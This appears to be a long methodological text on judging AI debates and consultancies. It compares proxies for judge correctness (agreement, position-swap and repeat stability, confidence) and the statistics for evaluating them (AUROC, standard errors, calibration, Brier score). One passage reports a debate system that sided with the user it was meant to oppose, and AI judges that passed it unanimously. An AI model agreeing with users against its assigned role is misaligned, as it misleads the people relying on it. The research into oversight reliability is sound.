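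Judges who read the same transcript can share errors that come from it. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor evidence. If several judges read such a transcript, all of them are likely to go wrong. In that experiment each judge read a newly generated debate, even when the question and protocol were the same. This removes the transcript as a source of shared errors but requires a new debate for each judge. It also means that the proxy measures agreement about the question across debates, rather than agreement about a single debate.

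AI judges can also share errors because they come from the same model family. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four AI judges to find the step where an AI agent's failed attempt went wrong. The judges fell into two lineages, so their opinions were not independent. One lineage tended to blame early steps, and the other blamed late ones or found no mistake. The paper concludes that agreement between judges overstates reliability unless researchers compute it across lineages.

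Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, found the same kind of clustering in a competition in which AI systems debated a simulated user. AI judges scored 4,000 responses on four criteria (Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner). Scores from two Claude models correlated at 0.84 on average, and scores from two GPT models at 0.77. In one debate about whether the Earth is flat, the system argued the same side as the user it was supposed to oppose. The official annotators failed its response on all four criteria, but all six leading AI judges passed it on all four.

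Miyaguchi and Johnston then tested whether consensus could identify the good judges. They estimated each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others, without labels, and compared the estimates with official F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's approvals that were deserved with the share of deserving responses it approved. The rank correlation was 0.50 for Relation, 0.37 for Quantity, 0.22 for Quality and 0.01 for Manner. Allowing for the links between related judges raised these figures only slightly, to between 0.08 and 0.58. The pool of judges was small, so each correlation is imprecise. But the result for Quality is hard to dismiss, because the six leading models agreed closely with one another on this criterion, yet none had an F1 above 0.29, while a baseline that approved every response had 0.38.

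#### Choosing the judges

If researchers drop inaccurate judges or give accurate ones more weight, their measure of agreement is no longer label-free, because both steps require the answer key. Khan and colleagues avoided this by screening 30 potential human judges without the key. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus and everyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. When they later checked the key, ranking the judges by accuracy gave a very similar order to ranking them by agreement.

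This is what one would expect when most verdicts are right. A judge with accuracy a agrees with an independent colleague of accuracy p with probability

(1 − p) + a(2p − 1),

which increases with a only if p is above 0.5. On questions that mislead most of the panel, the same filter would remove the best judges.

The filter also affects any agreement proxy tested on the remaining judges. Average agreement will be higher than in an unfiltered panel and will probably vary less, leaving less variation with which to predict accuracy. The filter also removes some of the dissenters who would have flagged a shared error. A relationship measured on such a panel applies only to panels chosen in the same way. Researchers could select judges on the quality of their explanations alone, or apply the same agreement filter on the value questions too, since it needs no answer key.

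#### Leaving out the judgment to be predicted

If a verdict's agreement score counts the verdict itself, it always includes one match, whether or not the verdict is correct. A lone dissenter would then score 1/2 on a panel of two and 1/10 on a panel of ten, although no other judge agrees in either case. Counting matches only among the other judges and dividing by m − 1, where m is the number of judges on the panel, gives both dissenters a score of zero.

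The overlap is a bigger problem when researchers use agreement to find the questions that judges handle well. Suppose every question is equally hard, and three independent judges are each right 70% of the time. Their verdicts are correct 93% of the time on questions where they are unanimous and 57% of the time on questions where they split two to one. A fourth judge would be right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, so 93% is a fair estimate for the first three judges' verdicts but too high for a new judge. To measure how well agreement identifies easier questions, researchers should compute agreement from some judges and accuracy from others.

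### Stability when the answers' positions are swapped

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears. To test an AI judge for this, researchers show it the same transcript twice, with the answer labels A and B swapped the second time. S is 1 if the same answer wins both times. Khan and colleagues could swap the labels in a finished transcript because their debaters never mentioned a name or a letter. They had to rerun debates in which a person asked questions, with the answers in the other order, because people refer to debaters by name or to answers by letter. If the judge picks a different answer after a rerun, the new arguments may be the cause rather than the new position.

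If a judge's verdict reverses when the order is swapped, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. So if a share f of transcripts produce reversals, average accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − f/2. A verdict that stays the same may still be wrong in both orders.

Khan and colleagues also compared swap stability with confidence, using GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model. They expected its confidence to be close to 50% whenever a swap changed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases, but its confidence in individual cases often stayed high. They report that in 25% of cases the model was more than 98% confident but still reversed its decision, though they don't make clear whether this is 25% of the reversals or of all judgments. Either way, testing swap stability revealed some unreliable verdicts that confidence would have missed.

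More recent models still have the problem to varying degrees. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested AI judges on pairs of responses. Among the 16 models it checked for consistency, the median reversal rate was 9% on a benchmark of general preferences and 17% on a harder one with objectively correct answers.

There is good evidence that swap stability helps to choose an AI judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often 13 models gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap. These rates had rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with the models' error rates on two benchmarks with known answers. The correlations compare models, so they do not show that a given model's stable verdicts are more often right than its unstable ones.

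#### Why people need a different swap test

Human judges would remember a debate they had already judged, so a different judge has to see the swapped version. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to a sample of 50 questions, and no annotator saw the same pair in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones.

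Those rates include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of position. To separate the two, researchers can give each order to several judges and compare how often judges disagree within an order and across orders. If a share x of judges picks the first answer in one order and a share y picks it in the other, disagreement across orders is higher on average by

(x − y)².

A swap that moves 20% of the judges thus adds only four percentage points of disagreement, which is far too little to detect on one question with a handful of people. Swap stability with human judges is therefore more useful averaged over a whole protocol than as a score for a single question. There may also be little position bias to measure, since Khan and colleagues found minimal position bias in people who judged debates.

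The position of the correct answer can bias the test. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, one of their benchmarks, lists the correct response first on every item, so they randomized the order. Without randomization, a judge who always picks the first response would be marked correct on every item in the original order and reverse every verdict after a swap, which would make instability look like a sign of accuracy. Researchers should randomize which answer comes first and choose which of the two verdicts to score without using the answer key.

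### Stability on repeated judgment

An AI judge can read the same transcript many times with no memory of earlier readings. After K reruns,

S = (number of reruns with the same verdict as the original) / K.

Ding used a similar measure, the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. The score depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Researchers should fix the temperature in advance and switch off caching, which would return a stored reply instead of a new judgment.

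This proxy has no good equivalent for human judges. Khan and colleagues never gave a judge two questions about the same story, so no judge answered the same question twice. Repeating a question to the same judge would mostly test memory, and giving it to a different judge would measure agreement between judges.

A judge can be stable without being accurate. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would give the same verdict on every rerun. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on reruns (reliability 0.992) but had the worst position bias of all 21 models. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two AI judges graded papers written by AI research agents. Each agreed with itself 93% to 100% of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 82% of the items, so at least one of them was consistently wrong on many of the rest. In *When No Benchmark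 Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) use stability across reruns as one piece of evidence for a safety score that has no labels to check it against, but they stress that stability does not prove the score reflects real-world safety.

Ding's experiment measured how well stability predicts correctness on difficult questions. Fifty-three students collected 265,000 answers from three 2025 OpenAI models on science and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between stability and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and subject. It was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest model, on science. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of that model's samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model was slightly more accurate and less consistent, and its stability correlated more strongly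 with correctness (0.35 against 0.20). These models answered questions directly rather than judging debates.

Khan and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several runs of a GPT-4-Turbo judge raised its accuracy by four percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. The minority verdicts must therefore have been wrong more often than right in debate, but not in consultancy. Repeat stability may thus be a useful proxy under one protocol but not under another.

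Memorized answers are the main leak. A model that saw the questions and their answers in training can return the right answer on every rerun, so stability looks like a sign of correctness. Value questions have no such answers to memorize. To check for memorization, researchers can give the judge the question without the debate, as Khan and colleagues did. Their AI judges were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

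### Consistent errors on financial exam questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested stability and agreement together on questions with professionally checked answers. They drew 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of an exam for financial analysts, an exam for market technicians, and a set of calculations from company reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, with three variants for each type of change. Some changes were superficial, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question or translating it. Others added irrelevant text, or changed the correct answer by reversing the question's meaning. One language model wrote the variants and another checked them. The models under test were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

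For each question and type of change, the researchers compared the answer to the original with the answers to the variants. Their consistency score for multiple-choice questions was

1 − H / log n,

where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if all differ. This gave 23,170 observations, which they split at a consistency of 0.8.

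| Consistency | Correct | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 errors, 60% were in the high-consistency group. In 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so a filter on consistency would have let all of them through.

Consistency helped identify errors, even though 60% of them were in the highly consistent group. That group contained nearly 90% of all observations, so an uninformative score would have left nearly 90% of the errors there. The error rate among the remaining observations was almost six times as high, and discarding them would have cut the overall error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Zhang and colleagues accept that consistency is informative, but object to treating it as proof of correctness.

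They also argue that a stricter threshold would not help, because the share of consistent errors hardly changes above 0.6. The formula partly explains this. Four multiple-choice answers can score only 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same observations. Testing whether a finer score could separate more of the errors would require more variants per question.

Checking whether the two models agreed did not solve the problem either. Of the 4,264 items both had answered, both were consistently wrong on 159, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of this excess must come from hard questions that both models tend to get wrong. The evidence is also weaker than the number of items suggests, because each question appears several times in altered form. Whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy.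 This would be worse in debate, where two judges who are both wrong about a two-answer question always agree.

The share of errors that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier analyst exam to 83% on the calculations. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating this share on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new field. This estimate is not possible for value questions.

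### Collecting all four from one experiment

One design can provide the data for every proxy. For each question and protocol, researchers generate two transcripts independently and give each to four human judges, two in each order. No judge sees a question twice. Each of the eight judgments includes a confidence rating and can be compared with three other verdicts on the same transcript and four on the other transcript, so researchers can see how much of the agreement comes from sharing a transcript. Comparing the two orders gives the average effect of position. An AI judge reads each transcript ten times in each order, which shows how stable its verdicts are when the order is swapped and when the same input is repeated.

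For 100 questions and two protocols, this takes 400 debates or consultancies, 1,600 human judgments and 8,000 AI judgments. The human judgments will usually be the main expense, and a study that drops the human swap test can use the judgments it saves to cover more questions. Besides the columns in the earlier example, the data file needs columns for the transcript, the order of the answers and, for AI judges, the model version, temperature and run number. The transcript column is needed to tell whether two judges agreed about a question or were misled by the same debate.

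## Measuring how well a proxy ranks correct above incorrect judgments

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well proxy scores separate correct judgments from incorrect ones under a given protocol. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on scores that estimate how certain a language model is of its answers, and found that about 60% of the papers used AUROC.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers lower a threshold on the score and plot the share of correct judgments that pass it against the share of incorrect judgments that pass it. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained why this area equals the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. Researchers can therefore compute it without drawing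 the curve, by pairing every correct judgment with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct one scores higher.

### Counting pairs by hand

Suppose eight judges each answer a different question after a debate. Five are right, with confidence ratings of 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Three are wrong, with ratings of 80, 65 and 60. Pairing every correct judgment with every incorrect one gives 15 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the correct judgment has the higher rating, ½ if the ratings tie, and 0 otherwise.

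| Correct judgment | Against wrong at 80 | Against wrong at 65 | Against wrong at 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| 70 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The total is 11, so AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. An uninformative score gives 0.5 on average, a perfect one gives 1, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to get higher scores than correct ones.

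AUROC can also be calculated from the Mann-Whitney test, a standard way to check whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The test ranks all eight ratings from lowest to highest, giving tied ratings the average of their ranks. The correct judgments have ranks 1.5, 4, 5.5, 7 and 8, which add up to 26. The Mann-Whitney statistic is this sum minus the smallest sum that five judgments could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, which leaves 11. Dividing 11 by the number of pairs of correct and incorrect judgments, 5 × 3 = 15, gives the same AUROC as before.

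AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so changing the 95 to 99, or squaring every rating, would leave it at 0.73. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) therefore chose it in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* to compare stated confidence, which models often report on a distorted scale, with agreement among repeated answers, which can take only a few values. For the same reason, AUROC can't detect overconfidence. A judge who is right 60% of the time when reporting 95% may still have an excellent AUROC.

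AUROC can ignore the confidence scale only if every judge uses the same one. In the earlier invented table of twelve judgments, AUROC is 0.61 with Ines and 0.90 without her. Many of the pairs that include her compare her uniformly high ratings with those of more cautious judges, and these comparisons are weak evidence of whether any one judge's confidence is informative. Researchers can check for this problem by computing AUROC separately for each judge who has enough correct and incorrect verdicts.

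### The standard error and the rarer outcome

Let θ be the AUROC, n₁ the number of correct judgments and n₀ the number of incorrect ones. Hanley and McNeil's standard error is

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(X₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(X₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

X₁ is the probability that two random correct judgments both outscore one random incorrect judgment. X₂ is the probability that one random correct judgment outscores two random incorrect ones. For planning a study, before any data exist, Hanley and McNeil suggest

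X₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and X₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

These expressions assume that the scores follow a particular distribution (the negative exponential), but several other distributions gave nearly the same standard error.

For a modest proxy with an AUROC of 0.60, X₁ is 0.429 and X₂ is 0.45. With 400 independent judgments, of which 80 are wrong, the bracketed term is 0.24 + 319 × 0.0686 + 79 × 0.09, or about 29.2. Dividing by 320 × 80 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034. The table shows two other cases.

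| Correct | Incorrect | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 80 | 0.034 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 244 | 156 | 0.028 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 920 | 80 | 0.031 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

With the total held at 400 judgments, raising the number of errors from 80 to 156 cuts the standard error from 0.034 to 0.028. Adding 600 correct judgments to the original 400 judgments, 80 of them errors, cuts it only to 0.031, and adding an unlimited number would cut it only to 0.029. Precision is limited by the number of judgments in the smaller group, which in most debate experiments is the errors. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller group. For 80 errors the rule gives 0.056, which is conservative but easy to compute.

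The AUROC is also harder to estimate precisely for weak proxies than for strong ones. If the AUROC were 0.90, the same 320 correct and 80 incorrect judgments would give a standard error of 0.015, less than half as large. *Resolving power* (2023) plotted the Hanley-McNeil formula for rare outcomes and found that the standard error peaks at an AUROC of around 0.6, about what a modest proxy would have.

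The formula is an approximation. The standard error it gives rises from 0.034 to 0.037 if researchers treat the errors as the group to detect and reverse the score, although the data are the same. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the formula tends to understate the variance and assumes no ties between correct and incorrect judgments. The paper also supplies a version that allows for ties. The formula does account for overlap between pairs. The 25,600 pairs in the example reuse the same 400 judgments, so they carry only about as much information as 210 pairs with no judgment in common.

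### Comparing two proxies on the same judgments

A laboratory that has collected both confidence and agreement, and wants to know which ranks judgments better, should not compare the two proxies' confidence intervals as if they came from separate studies. If the sample happens to contain several errors that look exactly like correct judgments, both proxies will probably do worse than usual, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference in their performance.

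DeLong's method, published in 1988, measures how much of the luck is shared. Vergara, Norambuena and colleagues (2008), in *StAR*, write out the formulas, which amount to this. For each correct judgment, compute the share of incorrect judgments that it outscores, counting ties as half. In the example of eight judgments, these shares are 1, 1, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.17. For each incorrect judgment, compute the share of correct judgments that outscore it, which gives 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. Both lists average 0.73, the AUROC. Its estimated variance is

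(variance of the first list) / n₁ + (variance of the second list) / n₀,

which is 0.119/5 + 0.043/3, or 0.038. The standard error is therefore about 0.20, so eight judgments say almost nothing about the proxy.

A second proxy produces two more lists for the same judgments. Replacing each variance in the formula with the covariance between the two proxies' corresponding lists gives the covariance of the two AUROCs. As with two protocols on shared questions, the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

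Suppose confidence has an AUROC of 0.60 and agreement has an AUROC of 0.66, again on 320 correct and 80 incorrect judgments. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.046, and the interval for the difference would run from −0.03 to 0.15. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to between 0.00 and 0.12. With a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 0.02 to 0.10 and excludes zero. The comparison is most precise when the two proxies rank the judgments similarly.

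According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, the method assumes that both scores are fixed before the test and that the cases are a random sample, drawn independently. Debate studies can easily break both conditions. If a laboratory combines confidence and agreement into one score and picks the weights that work best on the judgments used in the test, the score is not fixed in advance and will look better than it is. Several judgments on one question are not independent, especially when the score is agreement, because each judgment then helps determine the scores of the others.

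### Resampling whole questions and whole judges

If eight people judge a misleading question, all eight may be confidently wrong. Both the Hanley-McNeil formula and DeLong's method would treat those errors as independent. The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole questions, keeping all the judgments of a question together. Researchers compute every proxy's AUROC on the same resampled data, so that comparisons between proxies remain paired. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,000 resamples of medical questions, keeping all the models' Spanish and English answers to each question together.

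To generalize to new judges as well, researchers can draw both questions and judges with replacement, then weight each judgment by the number of times its question was drawn multiplied by the number of times its judge was drawn. A judgment whose question was drawn twice and whose judge was drawn three times counts six times. The resulting intervals tend to be slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. With only a handful of judges, though, no resampling scheme can show how judges in general vary, so the result applies only to those judges.

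Judgments sometimes need to be grouped by something other than question or judge. Carro and colleagues had some judges deliberate in small chat groups after reading a debate. Judges in the same group could influence one another's final verdicts, so the researchers treated each group as a unit in their statistical tests. A bootstrap would likewise resample whole groups.

Radiologists have the same problem when several readers rate the same scans, and they have developed formal models that estimate how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the readers and how much from the scans. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* compared ways of estimating the scans' contribution in simulations based on a real study. The calculated power was 0.106 with an unbiased method and 0.107 with DeLong's, which has a slight bias, so the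 choice of estimator seems to matter little once a model includes both readers and scans.

### Why the correlation changes with the share correct

When one variable can only be 0 or 1, the correlation used for Q(p) in the question-level analysis is called the *point-biserial correlation*. It uses the ordinary correlation formula, and researchers often report it because correlations are familiar. But its value depends on the share of judgments that are correct as well as on how well the proxy separates correct judgments from incorrect ones.

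In the example of eight judgments, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.41. Suppose each correct judgment were replaced by ten copies with the same rating, so that 50 of 53 judgments were correct. AUROC would still be 11/15, because each copy's rating would compare with those of the three errors just as the original's did. The correlation would fall to 0.19, because correctness would vary much less, leaving less variation for confidence to explain.

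Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives formulas for converting between the two measures. They assume that the scores of correct and incorrect judgments each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × z(θ),

where z(θ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share θ of the area below it. If a is the share of judgments that are correct, the correlation is

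r = d / √(d² + 1/[a(1 − a)]).

| AUROC | r at 50% correct | r at 80% correct | r at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.22 can therefore come from a proxy with an AUROC of 0.70 when judges are very accurate, or from a weaker proxy when judges are right half the time. When researchers compare protocols, one that makes judges more accurate could lower the correlation without making the proxy worse at ranking.

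Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, found the same effect in the records of 60,415 Canadian offenders when they related 109 yes-or-no items to an officer's overall rating of risk. Items further from an even split between yes and no tended to have smaller point-biserial correlations with the rating (r = −0.81 across the items). AUROC was the least affected of the six measures they tried.

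AUROC can still change with the share of correct judgments. The example with ten copies left the ratings of the correct judgments unchanged. If researchers instead add very easy questions, judges will probably be both correct and highly confident on them, and AUROC will rise because the proxy separates easy questions from harder ones. Within-question AUROC removes this effect by comparing only judgments on the same question.

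### Selective accuracy and coverage

A laboratory that plans to keep some verdicts and discard the rest needs to know how accurate the kept ones will be. For a threshold t, *coverage* is the share of judgments with a score of at least t, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those judgments that are correct. The eight judgments give this curve:

| Threshold | Judgments kept | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
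|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 100% | 63% |
| 65 | 6 | 75% | 67% |
| 70 | 5 | 63% | 80% |
| 80 | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 90 | 2 | 25% | 100% |

Selective accuracy dips at a threshold of 80 because the filter drops a correct judgment and keeps an error. Such dips are common in small samples, and a threshold may look especially good just by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold in advance or on separate questions. In the human data from Carro and colleagues, selective accuracy kept rising with the threshold, but most of the gain came by 75, where accuracy was 74%. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one percentage point.

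AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses it in this way for language models that may decline to answer, since it needs neither a threshold nor scores that work as probabilities. But two proxies with the same AUROC can suit very different purposes. Suppose that 80 of 100 judgments are correct, and that each proxy gives only a high or a low score:

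| | Correct with high score | Wrong with high score | AUROC | Coverage | Accuracy of those kept | Accuracy of those dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proxy | 20 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 0.60 | 21% | 95% | 76% |
| Lenient proxy | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.60 | 91% | 84% | 44% |

The strict proxy picks out a small set of verdicts that a laboratory could rely on, so it suits a laboratory that can discard four verdicts in five. The lenient proxy picks out nine suspicious verdicts that deserve a second judge, so it suits a laboratory that must answer nearly every question. The two proxies have the same AUROC, so selective accuracy at the coverage the laboratory needs is the better guide here.

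The two measures can also rank real systems differently. Madrid-García and colleagues gave AI models 52 patient descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses, and kept the answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.90. Microsoft-Decision-1 had a higher AUROC than Jev (0.81 against 0.74), but 11 of its 15 kept answers were correct, compared with 11 of 13 for Jev. With so few answers, either ranking could be due to chance. However, Microsoft-Decision-1 was also right less often overall and more overconfident, so more of its errors passed the fixed threshold, which would help explain the reversal.

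Selective accuracy depends on the overall share of correct verdicts, which is a serious drawback when there is no answer key to measure that share. If judges were right on only half the questions, and the strict proxy still gave high scores to 25% of correct and 5% of incorrect verdicts, its selective accuracy would be 83% instead of 95%. Jev's selective accuracy varied between tasks even within one medical specialty. On 172 exam questions, the 0.90 threshold kept about three quarters of Jev's answers, and 98.5% of those were correct. On the patient descriptions, it kept a quarter, of which 85% were correct. A laboratory that validates a filter on factual questions should expect at least this much uncertainty when it applies the filter to value questions.

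### Coarse scales, bunched scores and too few errors

AUROC works best when scores take many values. With coarse scores, many pairs tie, and each tie pulls AUROC towards 0.5. In the earlier debate and consultancy example, judges reported only 60 or 90. Just over half the pairs tied in debate, where the AUROC was 0.64, and 64% tied in consultancy, where it was 0.57. Finer ratings might have separated some of those pairs. Hanley and McNeil illustrate the loss using one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The loss was small because the reader was good and used the whole scale.

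Agreement and repeat stability can take only a few distinct values. With two repeated answers, the most common answer's share is either one half or one. Del and colleagues tested three AI models on 17 sets of questions. On science and engineering questions, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.67 with two answers and 0.76 with eight. A single stated confidence scored 0.74 on the same questions, and averaging agreement with confidence over two answers gave 0.80, partly because each measure can break the other's ties. Comparing confidence with agreement therefore also compares how many distinct values each can take, so researchers should report how many judges or reruns went into the agreement score.

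Bunching is worse than coarseness because the judges use only one of the scale's many levels. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small language models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, but this modest, seemingly usable signal came almost entirely from the few answers rated below the ceiling.

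Such a score can do little to rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones. If a judge is right 80% of the time and gives 92% of its verdicts the top rating, at most 8% of verdicts can be errors with a lower rating. The other errors, at least 12% of all verdicts, would tie with correct ones at the top. AUROC could not exceed 0.70, and no threshold could remove more than two fifths of the errors without rejecting every verdict. Cacioli concludes that such ratings fail a basic test of validity and that a deployed system could not act on them. That seems too strong if the few lower ratings fall mostly on errors, since the system could send those verdicts for review. But it could not use the ratings to pick out a small set of especially reliable verdicts.

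Larger models also give ratings that cluster together. In *K-Bench* (2026), three leading AI judges assessed the work of AI agents on scientific requests, and only 72 of their 4,806 assessments had a confidence below 0.7. Rewording the request for a rating is risky. When Cacioli offered ten verbal categories instead of a number, most of the models stopped answering the trivia questions properly, and their accuracy fell below 5%. Researchers should plot a histogram of ratings from a small pilot before choosing a scale. They should also report the share of ratings at the top value beside every AUROC. Cacioli's screen rejects a score if more than 95% of ratings fall on one side of 50%. In a two-answer debate, the judge's confidence in the chosen answer never falls below 50%, so the screen would reject every confidence score. Debate researchers therefore need to set the dividing line above 50%.

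The last weakness is a shortage of errors, which gets worse as judges become more accurate. On the medical exam questions, Madrid-García and colleagues reported AUROC only for models with at least five correct and five incorrect answers. Two of the most accurate models in the study, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have no AUROC because they made only one and four errors in 172 questions. Even the minimum of five gives an imprecise estimate. One model had exactly five correct answers on the patient descriptions, and the interval for its AUROC ran from 0.03 to 0.73. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.12 for an AUROC of 0.60 based on 172 judgments with five errors.

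With so few errors, a single doubtful entry in the answer key can also change the result. GPT-6 Sol's only error was on a 2011–2012 exam question about preventing hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, but most of the models chose bisphosphonates, which are bone-strengthening drugs. The researchers suspect that the key no longer reflects medical practice. The same question is one of the four that GPT-6 Luna got wrong, so a quarter of that model's incorrect group may have been correct.

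## Measuring the calibration of a proxy

AUROC measures whether high-scoring verdicts are right more often than low-scoring ones, but not how often either group is right. A laboratory that wants to know this needs a calibrated score, where, for example, 80% of the verdicts with a score of 80% are correct.

If scores are calibrated under every protocol, they can also be used to choose between protocols, because each protocol's average score equals its judge accuracy. In the earlier invented comparison, ranking by confidence wrongly put consultancy above debate because judges were underconfident after debates (72% confidence, 78% accuracy) and overconfident after consultancies (84% confidence, 66% accuracy).

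A calibrated score can still be useless for separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *Metacognition about the past and future* notes that people who must predict their success on a task can report their average success rate every time. Their predictions will be calibrated on average, but the AUROC will be 0.5.

### The reliability curve

A reliability curve plots the share of verdicts that are correct against the stated confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Suppose judges give 100 verdicts after debates, using only three ratings:

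| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | +5 points |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | +15 points |

The curve rises, so confidence is informative (AUROC 0.59), but the curve is too flat. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* measures overconfidence as average confidence minus the share correct, which is 77% − 72%, or 5 percentage points. This figure does not show the slight underconfidence at the bottom of the scale or the much larger overconfidence at the top.

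When judges can enter any number as their confidence, researchers sort the ratings into bins. *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* used bins 0.1 wide, from 0.5 to 1.0, and took the midpoint of each bin as the stated confidence. Using the average rating in each bin is safer, because with midpoints, judges who always enter 100% are treated as if they had entered 95%.

Researchers can also draw a separate calibration curve for each verdict. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* plots one curve for "match" and another for "no match" for people playing the role of fingerprint examiners. Debate judges who rule claims true or false might also be calibrated on one verdict and overconfident on the other.

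### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (s − c)², where s is the stated probability of being correct and c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. In the example it is 0.2075.

Let N be the number of verdicts and p the overall share correct. For each rating k, let n be the number of verdicts with that rating, s the rating and o the share of them that are correct. Then

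Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability is the sum over ratings of (n/N)(s − o)²,
- resolution is the sum over ratings of (n/N)(o − p)²,
- uncertainty is p(1 − p).

Reliability measures how far the curve lies from the diagonal, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of correct verdicts varies from one rating to another. *How to measure metacognition* describes resolution as the variance of the stated probabilities, but the two can differ when calibration is imperfect. Uncertainty depends only on judge accuracy. The equation is exact if every verdict in a group has the same rating, and approximate if the groups are bins of differing ratings.

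In the example, reliability is 0.0105, resolution is 0.0046 and uncertainty is 0.2016, so the Brier score is 0.0105 − 0.0046 + 0.2016 = 0.2075. If the judges had reported 65%, 70% and 80% instead of 60%, 75% and 95%, reliability would be zero and the score would fall to 0.197, but AUROC would stay at 0.59.

For calibrated scores, resolution divided by uncertainty is the square of the correlation between score and correctness. That correlation is about 0.15 here, so even with perfect calibration this proxy would improve the Brier score by less than 0.005 compared with reporting 72% for every verdict. The Brier score is therefore a poor tool for detecting a modest relationship.

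### What counts as a good Brier score

If judges give every verdict the same probability f, the Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

At f = 0.5 this is 0.25, whatever the accuracy. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an aviation experiment, uses 0.25 as the score for chance performance, and participants who had only ordinary weather-radar images scored about that. But judges who are right 70% of the time and always report 90% also score exactly 0.25, so this score does not prove that judges are guessing.

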